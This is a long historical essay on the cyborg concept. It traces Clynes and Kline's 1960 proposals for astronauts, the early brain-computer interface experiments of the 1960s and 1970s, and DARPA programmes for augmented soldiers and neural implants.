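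According to Clynes and Kline, the available capsules could deliver as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days. Researchers had used them in rats and rabbits, and in people to supply heparin, which prevents blood clots. An early model was 7 centimetres long and weighed 15 grams, which added 6 to 10 per cent to the weight of the 150- to 250-gram rats that carried it. The article includes a photograph of a 220-gram rat with a pump under its skin, captioned as one of the first cyborgs.

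The rat doesn't meet the definition, because its pump measured nothing and would have kept injecting regardless of what happened to the animal. The rat was also not adapting to a new environment. To extend self-regulation, the pump would need a sensor and a controller, and Clynes and Kline described such a system for blood pressure.

A sensor measures systolic pressure, the peak that occurs as the heart contracts, and a controller compares it with a reference value chosen for conditions in space. Suppose the reference is 120 millimetres of mercury. If the sensor reads 105, the pump releases an adrenergic drug, which acts like adrenaline and raises the pressure. If it reads 130, the pump releases a vasodilator, which widens the blood vessels and lowers the pressure. The controller then checks the next reading and corrects again, forming a closed loop that can run without the astronaut's awareness.

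Clynes and Kline thought such a system possible with the technology of 1960, provided that someone knew the best blood pressure for space, which nobody did because nobody had been there. They did not discuss other difficulties. A drug takes time to act and the pump cannot remove it, so the loop could overshoot like Wiener's steering engine. The body also regulates its own blood pressure. If the device raised the pressure above the body's target, reflexes would slow the heart to bring it down, and the two controllers would work against each other. The article mentions altering the body's own reference values, inside or outside the brain, which might avoid this conflict.

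Their radiation system had a different weakness in that it could not measure whether a dose of its protective drugs had worked. Its sensor would detect only radiation, and a pump would respond by injecting the drugs. The proposal relied on Air Force experiments in which a pair of chemicals had made monkeys more resistant to radiation.

### The boldest proposals

Clynes and Kline admitted that some of their ideas had to resemble science fiction, and *The Cyborg*, a history thesis at Utrecht University, argues that they drew on the science fiction of their day. Their solution to breathing in space was "Don't breathe!" An "inverse fuel cell" would take over from the lungs, splitting the carbon dioxide in the blood, removing the carbon and returning the oxygen. The astronaut could breathe normally again wherever there was air.

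This assumed a device that could handle the whole blood supply, and a solar or nuclear power source that a person could carry. An astronaut uses two pounds of oxygen a day by the article's estimate, and recovering that much from carbon dioxide takes at least 130 watts of continuous power. That is roughly the power the body gets from food, because the fuel cell would be reversing the chemistry by which the body burns it.

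For voyages of a year or longer, they proposed cooling the astronaut, because a cold body needs less oxygen, fluid and food. At ten pounds of these a day, one person would otherwise consume more than 1.6 tonnes in a year. Doctors might cool the skin, cool the blood as it passed through a tube from an artery to a vein, or induce hibernation by controlling the pituitary gland. They assumed that people could survive months in this state, and that the ship would run well enough for the crew to stay asleep.

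Clynes and Kline also hoped that cooling astronauts would let them leave the ship without a pressure suit. Liquids boil more easily at low pressure, but colder blood would be slower to boil. Even ice-cold water boils in a vacuum, so the tissues would still have to keep the blood under some pressure. Anyone that cold, though, would be unable to explore. According to a 1960 article in LIFE magazine, which Afflictor's *To Keep From Getting Numbed Their Brains Will Be Warmed* reproduces in part, the cyborgs' brains would get extra heat or stimulant drugs to counter this.

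On flights of a few weeks or months, by contrast, drugs then known as psychic energizers would keep the astronaut awake for all but a few hours a day. Clynes and Kline reported that efficiency in tests tended to rise on this regimen, and they assumed that the benefit would last for a whole flight.

Clynes and Kline's plan for mental illness departed furthest from their own definition of the cyborg, because the control loop would run through another person's judgement. They thought a psychotic episode on a long voyage was likely enough to justify carrying an emergency pump filled with antipsychotic drugs. Because people in such a state often deny that anything is wrong and might refuse treatment, they proposed that a companion or a controller on Earth should be able to trigger the injection. The plan assumed that someone millions of miles away could diagnose psychosis reliably, and that the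 astronaut's refusal should not count. It would have given other people control over his mind, although the device was meant to free him. Clynes and Kline conceded that nobody could yet design an automatic system for this condition.

### NASA's Cyborg Study

NASA paid for a study of the idea, and the final report, Robert Driscoll's *Engineering Man for Space*, appeared in 1963. According to Mullen's *Cyborg Astronaut Space Race Heats Up*, the report reviewed artificial organs and considered how drugs and hibernation might relieve the stress of spaceflight. It concluded that replacing the heart, lungs and kidneys, the organs that space travel strains most, was not feasible with the technology of the time. Experimenters had tested artificial hearts in dogs, but the artificial kidney was a dialysis machine the size of a refrigerator.

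Some specialists in space medicine also objected to the goal. *The Last Barrier Is Man Himself* (Rosenfeld, 1964), an article for LIFE, reported that Toby Freedman of North American Aviation and Hubertus Strughold of the Air Force expected the cyborg to prove unworkable and found the idea repugnant. Freedman still wanted to improve astronauts. He proposed an "Optiman" who would look normal but need as little oxygen as a Himalayan Sherpa and less food than a hermit. Gizmodo later made a similar distinction, guessing that the public would react very differently to a person altered almost beyond recognition than to milder combinations of human and machine.

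According to Rosenfeld, the contractor for NASA's cyborg work was the Hamilton Standard division of United Aircraft. The same company later built the life-support backpacks that Apollo astronauts wore on the Moon. Backpacks made sense for flights of that length. At ten pounds per person per day, three people on an eight-day trip would need 240 pounds of supplies, a small load for a Moon rocket. One suit of the early 1960s weighed 21 pounds, and its 50-pound pack supplied and renewed the air for six hours.

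A cabin can also do much of what the cyborg was meant to do. A thermostat and an air regulator on the wall keep the crew alive without their attention, just as an implant would. Engineers can make this equipment as large as they need, install a spare and repair it without surgery, and the crew can leave it behind when they come home. Mullen suggests that NASA lacked interest partly because people altered for space might not do well back on Earth. Vice dates the end of federal interest to the late 1960s.

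Clynes and Kline were right that the bubble can burst. In 1971 a valve on the Soviet spacecraft Soyuz 11 opened too early during the return to Earth. The cabin lost its air and all three cosmonauts, who had no pressure suits, died. The Soviet programme then put its crews in pressure suits for launch and re-entry, so that they had a second sealed enclosure if the cabin leaked.

Their case is better for long voyages, where supplies weigh more and rescue is impossible. Hibernation has lasted best of their proposals. NASA has given the engineering firm SpaceWorks a grant to investigate cooling astronauts into torpor on the way to Mars, a journey of about eight months. Mayo Clinic quotes Alejandro Rabinstein, a doctor who worked with the firm, as saying the aims are to reduce the crew's metabolic demands and make the journey easier to bear. He also expects that a cooled brain would form no memories.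 Research on even mild, drug-induced torpor in people is still at an early stage.

### How the word changed

In July 1960, before the article in *Astronautics* came out, LIFE published Fred Freeman's painting of a cyborg unreeling an electric cable on a distant planet. According to a later caption, reprinted on the web page *1960*, electrodes would control his heartbeat, temperature and breathing, and others in the pleasure centres of his brain would help him through the tedium of the trip. Four years later Rosenfeld described a man in a skintight suit with his mouth and nose sealed, his lungs partly collapsed and artificial organs attached to his body. These accounts still included the automatic regulation of the body, but readers would remember the man's strange appearance.

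Other writers then dropped the emphasis on space and self-regulation. The title of D. S. Halacy's *Cyborg: Evolution of the Superman* (1965), for which Clynes wrote an introduction, suggested a person of greater powers. David Rorvik's *As Man Becomes Machine* (1971) popularised the idea further and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs*, described a "melding" of human and machine and a new era of "participant evolution". The second phrase recalls the opening of the 1960 article, which invited people to take an active part in their own biological evolution. But melding is a much looser requirement than self-regulation, because it covers any mixture of flesh and machinery, including the bionic limbs of Martin Caidin's novel *Cyborg* (1972). By the 1990s, according to a Library Journal review on AbeBooks, most people took cyborgs to be "Terminator or Robocop types" with robotic strength and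 firepower.

Clynes disliked this, and in an interview for *The Cyborg Handbook* (1995) he complained that films such as *The Terminator* had made a monster out of an idea for enlarging human functions. He had a point, since the Terminator is a robot covered in living tissue, while the original cyborg was a person whose body needed help. But Clynes had stretched the word himself. A New York Times article of 1997, reproduced in the mailing-list post *MEDIA*, reports that he would count even a person riding a bicycle as a cyborg, because rider and machine are so closely linked. He also described further stages of the cyborg, some of which added no machine to the person. Cyborg II would manage emotions through mental exercises, III and IV would alter the genes, and V would separate the mind from the body. Clynes maintained that even these changes would leave the essence of being human as it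 was.

Donna Haraway, a historian of science who had trained as a biologist, gave the word a political use in her "Cyborg Manifesto" of 1985. She argued that science and technology had worn away the boundaries between human and animal, organism and machine, and the physical and the non-physical. People had long used such boundaries to claim that some social arrangements were natural. She also aimed the argument at fellow feminists who appealed to a natural womanhood shared by all women. Because a cyborg has no natural state to return to, she used it as an image of a politics in which people choose their alliances without first having to share an identity. She knew that the cyborg came from military and industrial research, but she did not think this had to determine how it was used. She criticized the image of the man in space as a fantasy of "an ultimate self untied at last from all dependency".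 *You Are Cyborg* (Kunzru, 1997), a profile for Wired, summed up her position by saying that we are already assimilated. Her claim is about how people classify themselves, so NASA's findings about artificial kidneys neither support nor weaken it.

### Hard cases

An automated insulin pump is the nearest thing in common use to the 1960 blood-pressure loop. A sensor under the skin estimates blood sugar every few minutes, a program compares the estimate with a target, and the pump adjusts the flow of insulin. It also acts with a delay, because insulin injected under the skin takes an hour or more to have its full effect. Users of many systems therefore still have to tell the system about meals, and Clynes and Kline wanted to abolish this kind of chore.

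Whether a pacemaker fits the definition depends on its design. The first one that surgeons implanted in a person, in Sweden in 1958, delivered pulses at a fixed rate, so, like the rat's pump, it did not regulate itself. Later models sense the heart's own beats and deliver a pulse only when a beat is late. These fit the definition, except that their wearers stay in the environment they were born in. Requiring a new environment would exclude almost every medical device, but dropping that condition would include devices that hardly anyone associates with cyborgs. For example, surgeons were already treating hydrocephalus before the word "cyborg" existed by implanting a valve that drains fluid from the brain whenever the pressure rises too high.

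Norton (2010) reads the condition more broadly. She argues that the real cyborgs of the 1960s were women who used the contraceptive pill or the intrauterine device, and that the hostile environment they had adapted to was men. The pill fits the drug-based side of the original proposal because its hormones act on the feedback between the brain and the ovaries, although the user still has to remember to take it.

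A powered prosthetic arm fails the test, although it looks much more like a cyborg's equipment. The wearer of the Boston Arm bent the elbow by deliberately tensing a muscle, and the arm regulated none of the body's internal quantities. A phone fails more completely, because it sits outside the body and constantly draws the user's attention. It counts only in the very wide sense of Kevin Kelly's *We, the Domesticated Cyborg*, published on The Technium, in which he argues that humans have been part technological since their ancestors chipped stone scrapers 2.5 million years ago. In that sense everyone has always been a cyborg, so the word no longer distinguishes one person or device from another.

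The film cyborg's strength also falls outside the definition, because a steel arm that can lift a car does nothing to keep its owner's temperature or blood pressure within limits. A spacesuit that controls its own air supply and pressure is closer to what Clynes and Kline had in mind, since it keeps a person alive in a new environment without needing much attention. However, it regulates the air around the body rather than the body itself.

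## The first brain-computer interfaces, 1963 to 1977

Clynes and Kline's devices would have kept an astronaut alive without his attention. A brain-computer interface (BCI), by contrast, has to carry out what its user intends. According to *The Evolution of Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, it must do this from brain activity alone, without help from nerves or muscles. Researchers began building such devices in the 1960s, but most of the early ones lacked a necessary part or relied on muscles.

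A BCI has five parts. A *sensor* picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or wires in the brain. The device then measures a *feature* of this recording, such as the strength of a rhythm or the number of times a cell fires in a second. The *decoder* is the rule that turns the feature into a command, and the *output* is whatever the command moves. *Feedback* is what the user sees, hears or feels of the result, which in turn affects the user's brain activity. For example, the decoder might move a pointer to the right whenever a certain cell fires more than twenty times a second, while the user watches the pointer on a screen.

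Three claims about these devices are easily confused. The first is that a machine can read a brain signal, meaning that it can tell from the signal what a person or animal is doing or about to do. The second is that the subject can learn to change the signal at will. The third, that the signal carries thought, is much stronger, because it means that a machine could recover what someone has in mind without that person first putting it into an agreed code.

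### Grey Walter's slide projector

The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter worked in Bristol with patients who had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain's surface most directly involved in movement. He let each patient look at slides from a carousel projector and press a button whenever they wanted the next one. The button was a dummy, and the amplified signal from the patient's electrode advanced the slides.

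Most people who know of this experiment know it from a 1992 article on consciousness by the philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne. In their retelling, the patients were startled because the projector seemed to anticipate them. The slide changed when they were about to press the button but had not yet decided to, and they found themselves pressing it anyway, worried that they would skip a slide.

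Dennett and Kinsbourne explain the surprise by the timing of the feedback. When we start a movement, the brain expects to see its effect after a certain interval, and here the effect came too early. Grey Walter could have tested this by lengthening a delay between the electrode and the projector until the slides no longer seemed to come early, but he apparently never did. Dennett and Kinsbourne add that even this test would have measured only the expected interval, not when the patient became conscious of deciding.

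If the experiment happened as described, it is good evidence that a machine can read an intended movement slightly before it occurs. But the only source that Dennett and Kinsbourne cite is a talk that Grey Walter gave at Oxford in 1963. They don't say how many patients took part or how often the projector advanced when nobody wanted a new slide. Grey Walter usually published his work, and a biographical article, *Dr. W. Grey Walter*, credits him with 170 scientific publications. An admiring obituary, *W. Grey Walter*, says that he would sometimes "take the word for the deed" and describe things he had only planned as accomplished. The result is plausible, since later experiments also found brain activity before voluntary movements, but it is safer to treat the slide projector as an anecdote than as an established first.

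### Delgado's bulls

José Delgado, a Spanish physiologist at Yale, sent signals in the opposite direction, from a transmitter into the brain. In his best-known demonstration, he stood in a bullring in southern Spain with a cape and a radio transmitter and stopped a charging bull by pressing a button.

Delgado never published the work in a scientific journal. The fullest account is a chapter he wrote in 1981 for a Spanish encyclopedia of bullfighting. Marzullo (2017) translated and summarised it in *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado's Radio Controlled Bulls*, and dates the demonstration to 1964 rather than the more usual 1963. Delgado and the ranch hands inserted bundles of fine steel wires into the motor cortex and two deeper structures, the caudate nucleus and the thalamus. Delgado described two animals, each weighing 200 to 280 kilograms.

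Delgado raised the current in the left caudate of the first bull, Cayetano, step by step. At 0.1 milliamperes nothing happened. At 0.5 the bull turned his head to the left and held it there, at 0.7 he spun in a full circle, and at 0.9 he circled faster. Current on the right side made him turn to the right. The second bull, Lucero, stopped mid-charge at 1 milliampere and stood still, breathing and blinking. When the current ended, he charged again at once. Once, the equipment failed and Lucero reached Delgado, who was frightened but unhurt.

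The public heard this described as control over an animal's temper or will. In *'Matador' With a Radio Stops Wired Bull*, a front-page report for The New York Times, Osmundsen (1965) wrote that the bull was obeying commands in his brain. Delgado wrote that Lucero's aggressiveness had disappeared. Peter Snyder, whose father worked in Delgado's laboratory, argues in *Peter Snyder about Jose Delgado*, an interview on the podcast Stimulating Brains, that the current interfered with the bull's movement but did not change his mood, and that Delgado knew it. Other researchers had already found that stimulating the caudate forced animals to turn their heads. In cats, a weak current stopped all movement and a stronger one made the animal turn.

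Delgado's own results mostly favour Snyder. A calmed bull would be unlikely to resume his charge the moment the current stopped. The same stimulation also made bulls stop walking or chewing, which suggests that it stopped movement in general. When Delgado tried to make docile bulls aggressive, he produced only bodily movements.

However, Delgado reported that after repeated stimulation the bulls tolerated people in the ring for several minutes without attacking. Halting the bulls only while the current was on cannot explain this, although tiredness might, and he gave no counts. The match with earlier research is also imperfect, because Snyder cites studies in which animals turned away from the stimulated side, whereas Cayetano turned towards it. Apparently nobody examined the bulls' brains afterwards to see where the wires were, so the dispute is unlikely to be settled.

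On either reading, Delgado had no decoder and took no commands from the animal. His experiments with bulls are evidence that an electric current can disrupt behaviour, but they don't support any of the three claims about brain signals.

### Morse code from the alpha rhythm

Recording from the human scalp began long before these implants. The German psychiatrist Hans Berger made his first recording of human brain waves in 1924 and began to publish in 1929. According to World Neurology's *From Animal Spirits to Brain-Computer Interface* (2024), other scientists accepted the finding only after the British physiologists Edgar Adrian and Bryan Matthews confirmed it. Adrian and Matthews (1934) attributed the most prominent wave, the alpha rhythm, to a group of cells at the back of the brain that tend to fire together when nothing disturbs them. Seeing something breaks up the rhythm because the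 cells receive many different signals and stop firing together.

Dewan (1967), in *Occipital Alpha Rhythm Eye Position and Lens Accommodation*, reported that people could learn to control their alpha rhythm and use it, with a computer program, to send Morse code. The sensor was an electrode on the scalp, the feature was whether the rhythm was present, and the program was the decoder.

The 2011 review *Brain computer interfaces for communication and control* describes how Dewan explicitly told his users to change their brain waves by moving their eyes. The skill they learned was therefore partly control of the eye muscles, and anyone who can move their eyes at will could send Morse code more simply by blinking. The system does not meet the definition above, which requires brain activity alone. This mattered less to Dewan, who worked at an Air Force research laboratory and presented the method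 as a way to find out how the alpha rhythm is blocked and unblocked.

### Rewarding a single neuron

The clearest evidence for learned control came from monkeys. For *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969), the physiologist Eberhard Fetz recorded from one neuron at a time in the motor cortex of awake rhesus monkeys. The monkey received a food pellet whenever the neuron fired fast enough, and it usually also got feedback from a sound or visual display that followed the firing rate. In one version, according to Fetz's lecture slides, the monkey used the neuron to move the arm of a meter.

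After several training sessions, the monkeys could raise the firing rate of a newly found cell by 50 to 500 per cent. The decoder was very simple, since it only had to follow the rate of one cell. The monkey did most of the adapting, as it had to discover by trial and error what made the meter move.

Cells in the motor cortex fire when an animal moves, so the monkey may simply have learned to make the cell fire by tensing a muscle. Fetz and his colleague Dom Finocchio examined this possibility in *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity* (1971). They held the monkey's arm in a cast, recorded one cortical cell together with four arm muscles, and rewarded different combinations of activity, including bursts from the cell while the muscles stayed quiet. The cell and certain muscles were consistently active together in several of the tasks, but the monkey could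 separate them when rewarded for doing so.

That result weakens the muscle explanation without ruling it out. The arm has about nineteen major muscles, and the monkey could also have moved another part of its body. General excitement is another possible explanation, because many neurons might fire faster in an aroused monkey. *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980) describes 38 experiments on two monkeys that tested this by also recording a second neuron on the opposite side of the brain. Both cells changed their firing when the monkey began the task, but the second showed no further significant change as the monkey gained control of the rewarded cell, so the control was fairly specific.

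This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a BCI, because if a brain can learn what a device responds to, the engineers need not fully understand the signal. In his television analogy, Bush passed over the problem of how to interpret what a nerve carries. That problem becomes smaller if the user can learn a new code, though someone still has to choose a feature of the signal that the user can change.

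### Predicting a movement from several neurons

At about the time Fetz's monkeys were learning to produce a signal with no fixed meaning, Humphrey, Schmidt and Thompson tried to work out what the motor cortex was already signalling. They recorded from several neurons at once while a monkey made simple arm movements. In *Predicting measures of motor performance from multiple cortical spike trains* (1970), they reported that small sets of cells were enough to predict the movement's course rather accurately in real time.

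Humphrey and Hochberg (1995), in *Intracortical Recording of Brain Activity for Control of Limb Prostheses*, later explained the calculation for a monkey that pushed with its wrist against a fixed support. The quantity to predict was torque, the turning force at the joint. With between three and five cells, the prediction takes this form:

torque at time *t* ≈ smoothed value of [*w*₁*f*₁(*t* − *d*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*t* − *d*) + …]

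Here *f*₁ is the firing rate of the first cell and *w*₁ is its weight, which sets how much the cell contributes to the prediction. The delay *d* allows for the time a signal takes to travel from the cortex to the muscle and make it contract. The smoothing is needed because a muscle responds too slowly to follow every change in a neuron's firing. The prediction roughly matched the real torque with one cell and improved with five.

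Humphrey recalled that researchers found this remarkable, because many thousands of neurons take part in such a contraction and few people thought anyone understood the system well enough to simulate it. But he and Hochberg also called the early simulations trivial compared with what a natural arm movement would require, with several joints moving in different directions while other muscles hold the rest of the arm steady.

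The experimenters had also selected the cells, and because the monkey had a working arm, they could choose the weights by comparing the predicted torque with the real one. A paralysed patient produces no movement to compare. Humphrey and Hochberg warned that the map of the body in the motor cortex changes with experience and may look different after an injury. Despite these limits, the work is the period's strongest evidence that a machine can read a brain signal.

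### Vidal's maze

In *Toward Direct Brain-Computer Communication*, Jacques Vidal (1973), a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked whether electrical signals from the brain could carry information between a person and a computer, or control external devices such as prostheses. According to History of Information's *Jacques Vidal Coins the Term "Brain-Computer Interface"*, this paper was the first to use the term that gave the field its name.

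Vidal then tried to answer the question using human volunteers and scalp electrodes, under a contract from ARPA, the agency that had employed Licklider. *Biocybernetic Control in Man-Machine Interaction* (Vidal, Buck, Hickman and colleagues, 1976) describes the test, which he published the following year. The volunteer sat in front of a screen that showed a maze with a movable marker, which the group called the mouse. Four "keys" around the maze stood for up, down, left and right, and the volunteer moved the mouse by looking at one of them.

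A diamond-shaped checkerboard then flashed briefly between the keys. Someone looking at the top key saw the flash below the point of gaze, and someone looking at the left key saw it to the right. The flash produces an evoked response, a brief change in the electrical activity at the back of the head, whose shape depends on where in the field of view the flash appears. The computer used the response to work out which key the person was looking at, and moved the mouse.

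Before a session, the computer collected between ten and a hundred responses for each direction. It then calculated a rule for telling the directions apart, using the ten most informative measurements from five electrodes. During the test it discarded recordings in which it detected interference from the eyes or face, and it returned "don't know" if a response did not fit any direction well enough. Earlier researchers had usually averaged many responses to make the pattern stand out from the rest of the brain's activity. Vidal's system classified each response on its own, which made it fast enough to steer with.

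The maze test combined all five parts of a BCI in a working loop, and Vidal's group reported that it succeeded with almost any volunteer. Performance improved over the first two or three runs and then levelled off. The group doubted that the volunteers had learned to change their evoked responses, which were thought to resist training. They suggested that the volunteers had instead learned to avoid muscle activity and distracting thoughts that interfered with the recording. The test is therefore good evidence that a computer could read brain responses, but only weak evidence that people could learn to control them.

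Like Dewan's method, Vidal's system depended on the eyes. Vidal took care to keep electrical signals from eye movement out of the recording, but the volunteer still had to look at a key. An eye-tracking camera could in principle have given the same command without any recording from the brain.

### What the signals carried

In the table, "reading" means that the signal let someone tell what the subject was doing or about to do. The table omits Delgado's bulls because he used their electrodes only to deliver current.

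| Experiment | Feature | Output | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey Walter's projector | Activity in the motor cortex before a button press | Next slide | Reading, if the account is accurate |
| Dewan's Morse code | Alpha rhythm at the scalp | Dots and dashes | Learned control, by way of the eyes |
| Fetz's neurons | Firing rate of one cell | Meter arm and food | Learned control |
| Humphrey and colleagues' predictions | Firing rates of several cells | Calculated course of a movement | Reading |
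| Vidal's maze | Evoked response to a flash | Movement through a maze | Reading, with a little learning |

None of these experiments supports the claim that the signal carries thought. Dewan's came closest, because his users could spell out any sentence in Morse code. But they chose the words first and then produced the signal for each letter, as a telegraph operator does. Nobody could have learned anything from the electrodes about a word that a user decided not to send. Vidal's computer received even less information, at most two bits for each choice among four keys. It could identify which way the volunteer wanted to go, but not the route they had planned or their reasons.

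Vidal's group also considered more ambitious uses. In their 1976 report, they listed situations that might justify a brain link, including those in which a person deliberately withholds information or is not conscious of having it. Their examples were stress detection and face recognition. The maze experiment gave no reason to expect such uses to work, because it depended on the volunteer cooperating by looking at the right key.

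### From pilots to paralysed patients

The researchers had very different hopes for their work, and Delgado's were the largest. According to *Neurorights in History*, his 1969 book *Physical Control of the Mind* ends with his vision of a "psychocivilized society". He thought brain stimulation could treat mental disorders and help people live together peacefully. Fetz's method led to a more modest medical trial, in which Wyler, Fetz and Ward (1974) rewarded monkeys for controlling the firing of epileptic neurons and counted the animals' seizures before, during and after the training.

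Vidal's group wrote mainly about operators of complicated machines. A pilot in combat might have no hand free, or might be unable to move against the force of a tight turn. In an emergency, a brain signal might arrive sooner than a movement. The group also mentioned spacecraft crews in a "low metabolism state", much like the cooled astronauts that Clynes and Kline had imagined. They listed permanent paralysis and artificial limbs as one use among several. The maze test was poorly suited to a pilot in combat, who would have had to look away from the fight to choose a key.

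Research at the US National Institutes of Health had aimed mainly to help paralysed people from the start. Karl Frank, a scientist there, reasoned in the late 1960s that if surgeons could record safely from human neurons for long periods, the signals might move an artificial limb or stimulate a patient's own paralysed muscles. He founded a laboratory for this work in 1968 and a programme of grants to outside researchers in the early 1970s. Frank also hoped to help deaf and blind people by stimulating the brain areas for hearing and sight.

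Research with scalp electrodes later moved in the same direction. *Talking off the top of your head* (1988) describes a system that displayed the alphabet on a screen and used a brain response called the P300 to identify the letter a person was attending to. Its intended users included "locked-in" patients, who are conscious but cannot use any muscles to communicate. The definition of a brain-computer interface in *The Evolution of Brain-Computer Interfaces* now includes the purpose of giving people with severe motor impairments a new channel of communication.

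Paralysed people have more to gain from a brain link because they have fewer alternatives. A healthy person already has hands and a voice, which are faster than anything these experiments achieved and need no surgery. Many disabled people also had better options. Amputees could use muscle signals, as wearers of the Boston Arm did, and by 1995 some people with spinal injuries could operate a paralysed hand by moving a shoulder. Humphrey and Hochberg judged such methods clearly preferable to recording from the brain because they were easier and less risky. The exceptions were patients with injuries high in the neck, who might have no useful muscle signal left.

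## Military programmes for augmented soldiers and human-machine teams

Most soldiers have working hands and voices, so a military brain link has to offer them something that a joystick or radio does not. The US Defense Department has looked for such an advantage since the 1970s, mainly through its research agency ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972. For much of that period, the department has also tried to give machines a larger share of the work.

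Augmenting soldiers and teaming them with machines are different aims. Augmentation changes the soldier, for example by giving a pilot a headset that picks up commands to a drone. Human-machine teaming is the military's term for dividing work between people and partly autonomous machines, as when a drone can fly itself to a point on a map and the pilot no longer has to steer. DARPA has sometimes justified brain interfaces as a means of teaming, but a working interface would not show that the person using it still contributes anything.

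### Biofeedback and biocybernetics

Between 1970 and 1975, ARPA made its first attempt to change the soldier by funding research on biofeedback, in which instruments show people a measurement of their own body and they learn by trial and error to change it. The technique needed no link to a weapon or vehicle. In *Self-Regulation as an Aid to Human Effectiveness and Biocybernetics Technology and Behavior*, Benshoff (1976) illustrates the hope with a pilot whose damaged aeroplane may crash. If he could slow his heart and lower his blood pressure at will, he might also act more calmly.

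People could learn this kind of control, but it did not reliably improve their work. The most promising results came from training people to suppress the theta rhythm, a slow brain wave that tends to increase with drowsiness. College students who suppressed it kept watch more efficiently, and trained radar observers in a laboratory needed fewer sweeps to spot a target. But the technique made no significant difference to 14 petty officers on a three-hour watch at a naval air station, and 19 Navy volunteers showed no benefit in a three-hour sonar test. The researchers suggested that suppressing theta helps only people whose alertness is already slipping. Benshoff concluded that the whole programme's few interesting laboratory results "evaporated" in more complex tasks outside the laboratory.

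ARPA launched a second programme in the 1974 fiscal year, called "close-coupled man-machine systems", or biocybernetics. Daly's *Close Coupled Man Machine Systems Research Biocybernetics*, the programme manager's closing report, begins with an imbalance between computer and operator. A computer can easily fill any number of displays with data, while the operator can reply only through a few slow channels that may already be busy. Signals from the body might provide another channel. The planners expected the imbalance to last because they presumed that no machine, however sophisticated, would eliminate the need for an operator.

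The projects covered much more than Vidal's maze. A Harvard group worked on a "silent fast typewriter", which would read letters from faint activity in the finger and thumb muscles. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured the pupil, which widens slightly with mental effort. At the Stanford Research Institute, Lawrence Pinneo tried to identify words in brain waves, assuming that each word a person thinks produces a distinguishable signal at the scalp. TIME described a demonstration in which a woman directed a moving dot just by thinking about what it should do. If the assumption had held for words in general, it would have supported the claim that brain signals carry thought. But Daly's budget summary for 1976 to 1979 does not list the institute among the contractors.

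The University of Illinois received more than three-quarters of the money in that summary, or about $2.7 million if the figures are in thousands of dollars. Its researchers studied the P300, a brain response to surprising events that matter to the task. They found that the timing of the response indicates how long a person takes to categorise an event, and its size indicates how unexpected and relevant the event was. An engineer could use this to tell whether a pilot had noticed a warning, so the P300 was more useful for monitoring operators than for letting them control a machine.

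Groups at Illinois and Los Angeles built closed loops in the laboratory, but nobody built one in a realistic setting, which Daly called the programme's major unfulfilled objective. She blamed budget cuts and added that a full demonstration would have cost more than its scientific results were worth. The biofeedback trials had already given reason to doubt that laboratory results would hold up in the field.

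### From the cognitive cockpit to the prosthetic arm

DARPA returned to monitoring in about 2001 with Augmented Cognition, a programme that aimed to adapt equipment to the user's mental state. *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* describes its "cognitive cockpit", which would record a pilot's brain activity and adjust the cockpit in real time, partly by presenting information through the least burdened sense. A pilot whose eyes were busy might hear a warning instead of seeing it. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, the programme's third phase concentrated on sensing the user's state automatically, and the last phase, planned to run through fiscal 2006, was meant to produce an operational system. No such cockpit appears to have entered regular service.

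The Brain-Machine Interfaces programme of 2002 used implants inside the skull. In 2003 a DARPA-funded group at Duke University reported that monkeys could reach and grasp with a robot arm using signals from electrodes in the brain, eventually without moving their own arms. The group predicted movement from weighted firing rates, as Humphrey's group had, but it used many more neurons and let the monkeys see the result and adjust.

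Healthy soldiers could not reasonably have such an operation, so patients benefited first. Revolutionizing Prosthetics began in 2006 in response to the number of troops losing arms in Iraq and Afghanistan. Defense Media Network reports that DARPA and the company DEKA delivered prosthetic limbs to the Walter Reed military hospital in late 2016. Wearers can control the DEKA arm with muscle signals or sensors on their feet, so it needs no brain implant.

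The same programme also tested implants. In 2012 surgeons in Pittsburgh placed two grids of electrodes in the motor cortex of Jan Scheuermann, a woman paralysed from the neck down, and she learned to move a robotic arm. Three years later DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, disclosed that Scheuermann had also steered a simulated F-35 fighter. According to Prabhakar, she thought about controlling the aeroplane directly, not about moving a joystick. The demonstration suggests that a person can apply the same brain signals to a machine unlike an arm. A military case for the implant would require a comparison with a trained pilot using ordinary controls, which the demonstration did not include.

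Restoring Active Memory (RAM), which began soon after 2013, was also medical. According to Electronics360, it aimed to model how the brain organises memories and build the models into devices for patients with memory loss, typically from brain injury. In 2018 a team led from the University of Pennsylvania reported on 25 patients who already had electrodes in their brains to treat epilepsy. A program used their brain activity to predict when they were about to fail to learn a word, and stimulated the brain only then. The patients recalled about 15 per cent more words as a result. This is good evidence that closed-loop stimulation helps memory, though it was tested in people whose illness often impairs memory.

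*DARPA-funded efforts in the development of novel brain-computer interface technologies* (2015) divides the agency's programmes into those that restore function and those that improve training and performance. Most of the clear successes with implants were in restoring function, and healthy soldiers had little reason to accept the surgery.

### A million neurons, and a headset without surgery

DARPA's *Bridging the Bio-Electronic Divide* (2016) announced Neural Engineering System Design (NESD), a plan to connect with up to a million neurons through an implant no larger than one cubic centimetre. Implants approved for people at the time had about a hundred channels, each mixing signals from tens of thousands of neurons. DARPA expected to spend up to $65 million on the programme over four years.

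The purpose was still medical. Four of the six teams worked on vision and two on hearing and speech, according to DARPA's *Towards a High-Resolution, Implantable Neural Interface* (2017). Even a million neurons would be about 0.001 per cent of the 86 billion in a human brain. The team at Brown University planned to scatter up to 100,000 wireless sensors, called neurograins, on or in the cortex. Its share of the funding was up to $19 million over four years, according to Brown's *Brown to receive up to $19M to engineer next-generation brain-computer interface* (2017).

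DARPA announced its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme in 2018, explicitly for healthy soldiers. In IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Wants Brain Interfaces for Able-Bodied Warfighters*, programme manager Al Emondi said that most earlier technologies had required surgery and that "what got us here won't take us there." DARPA's *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018) explains that the main obstacle is physical, because skin, skull and brain tissue scatter and weaken signals. The four-year programme was meant to end with someone using a two-way interface in a military task, perhaps with drones or a cyber-defence system.

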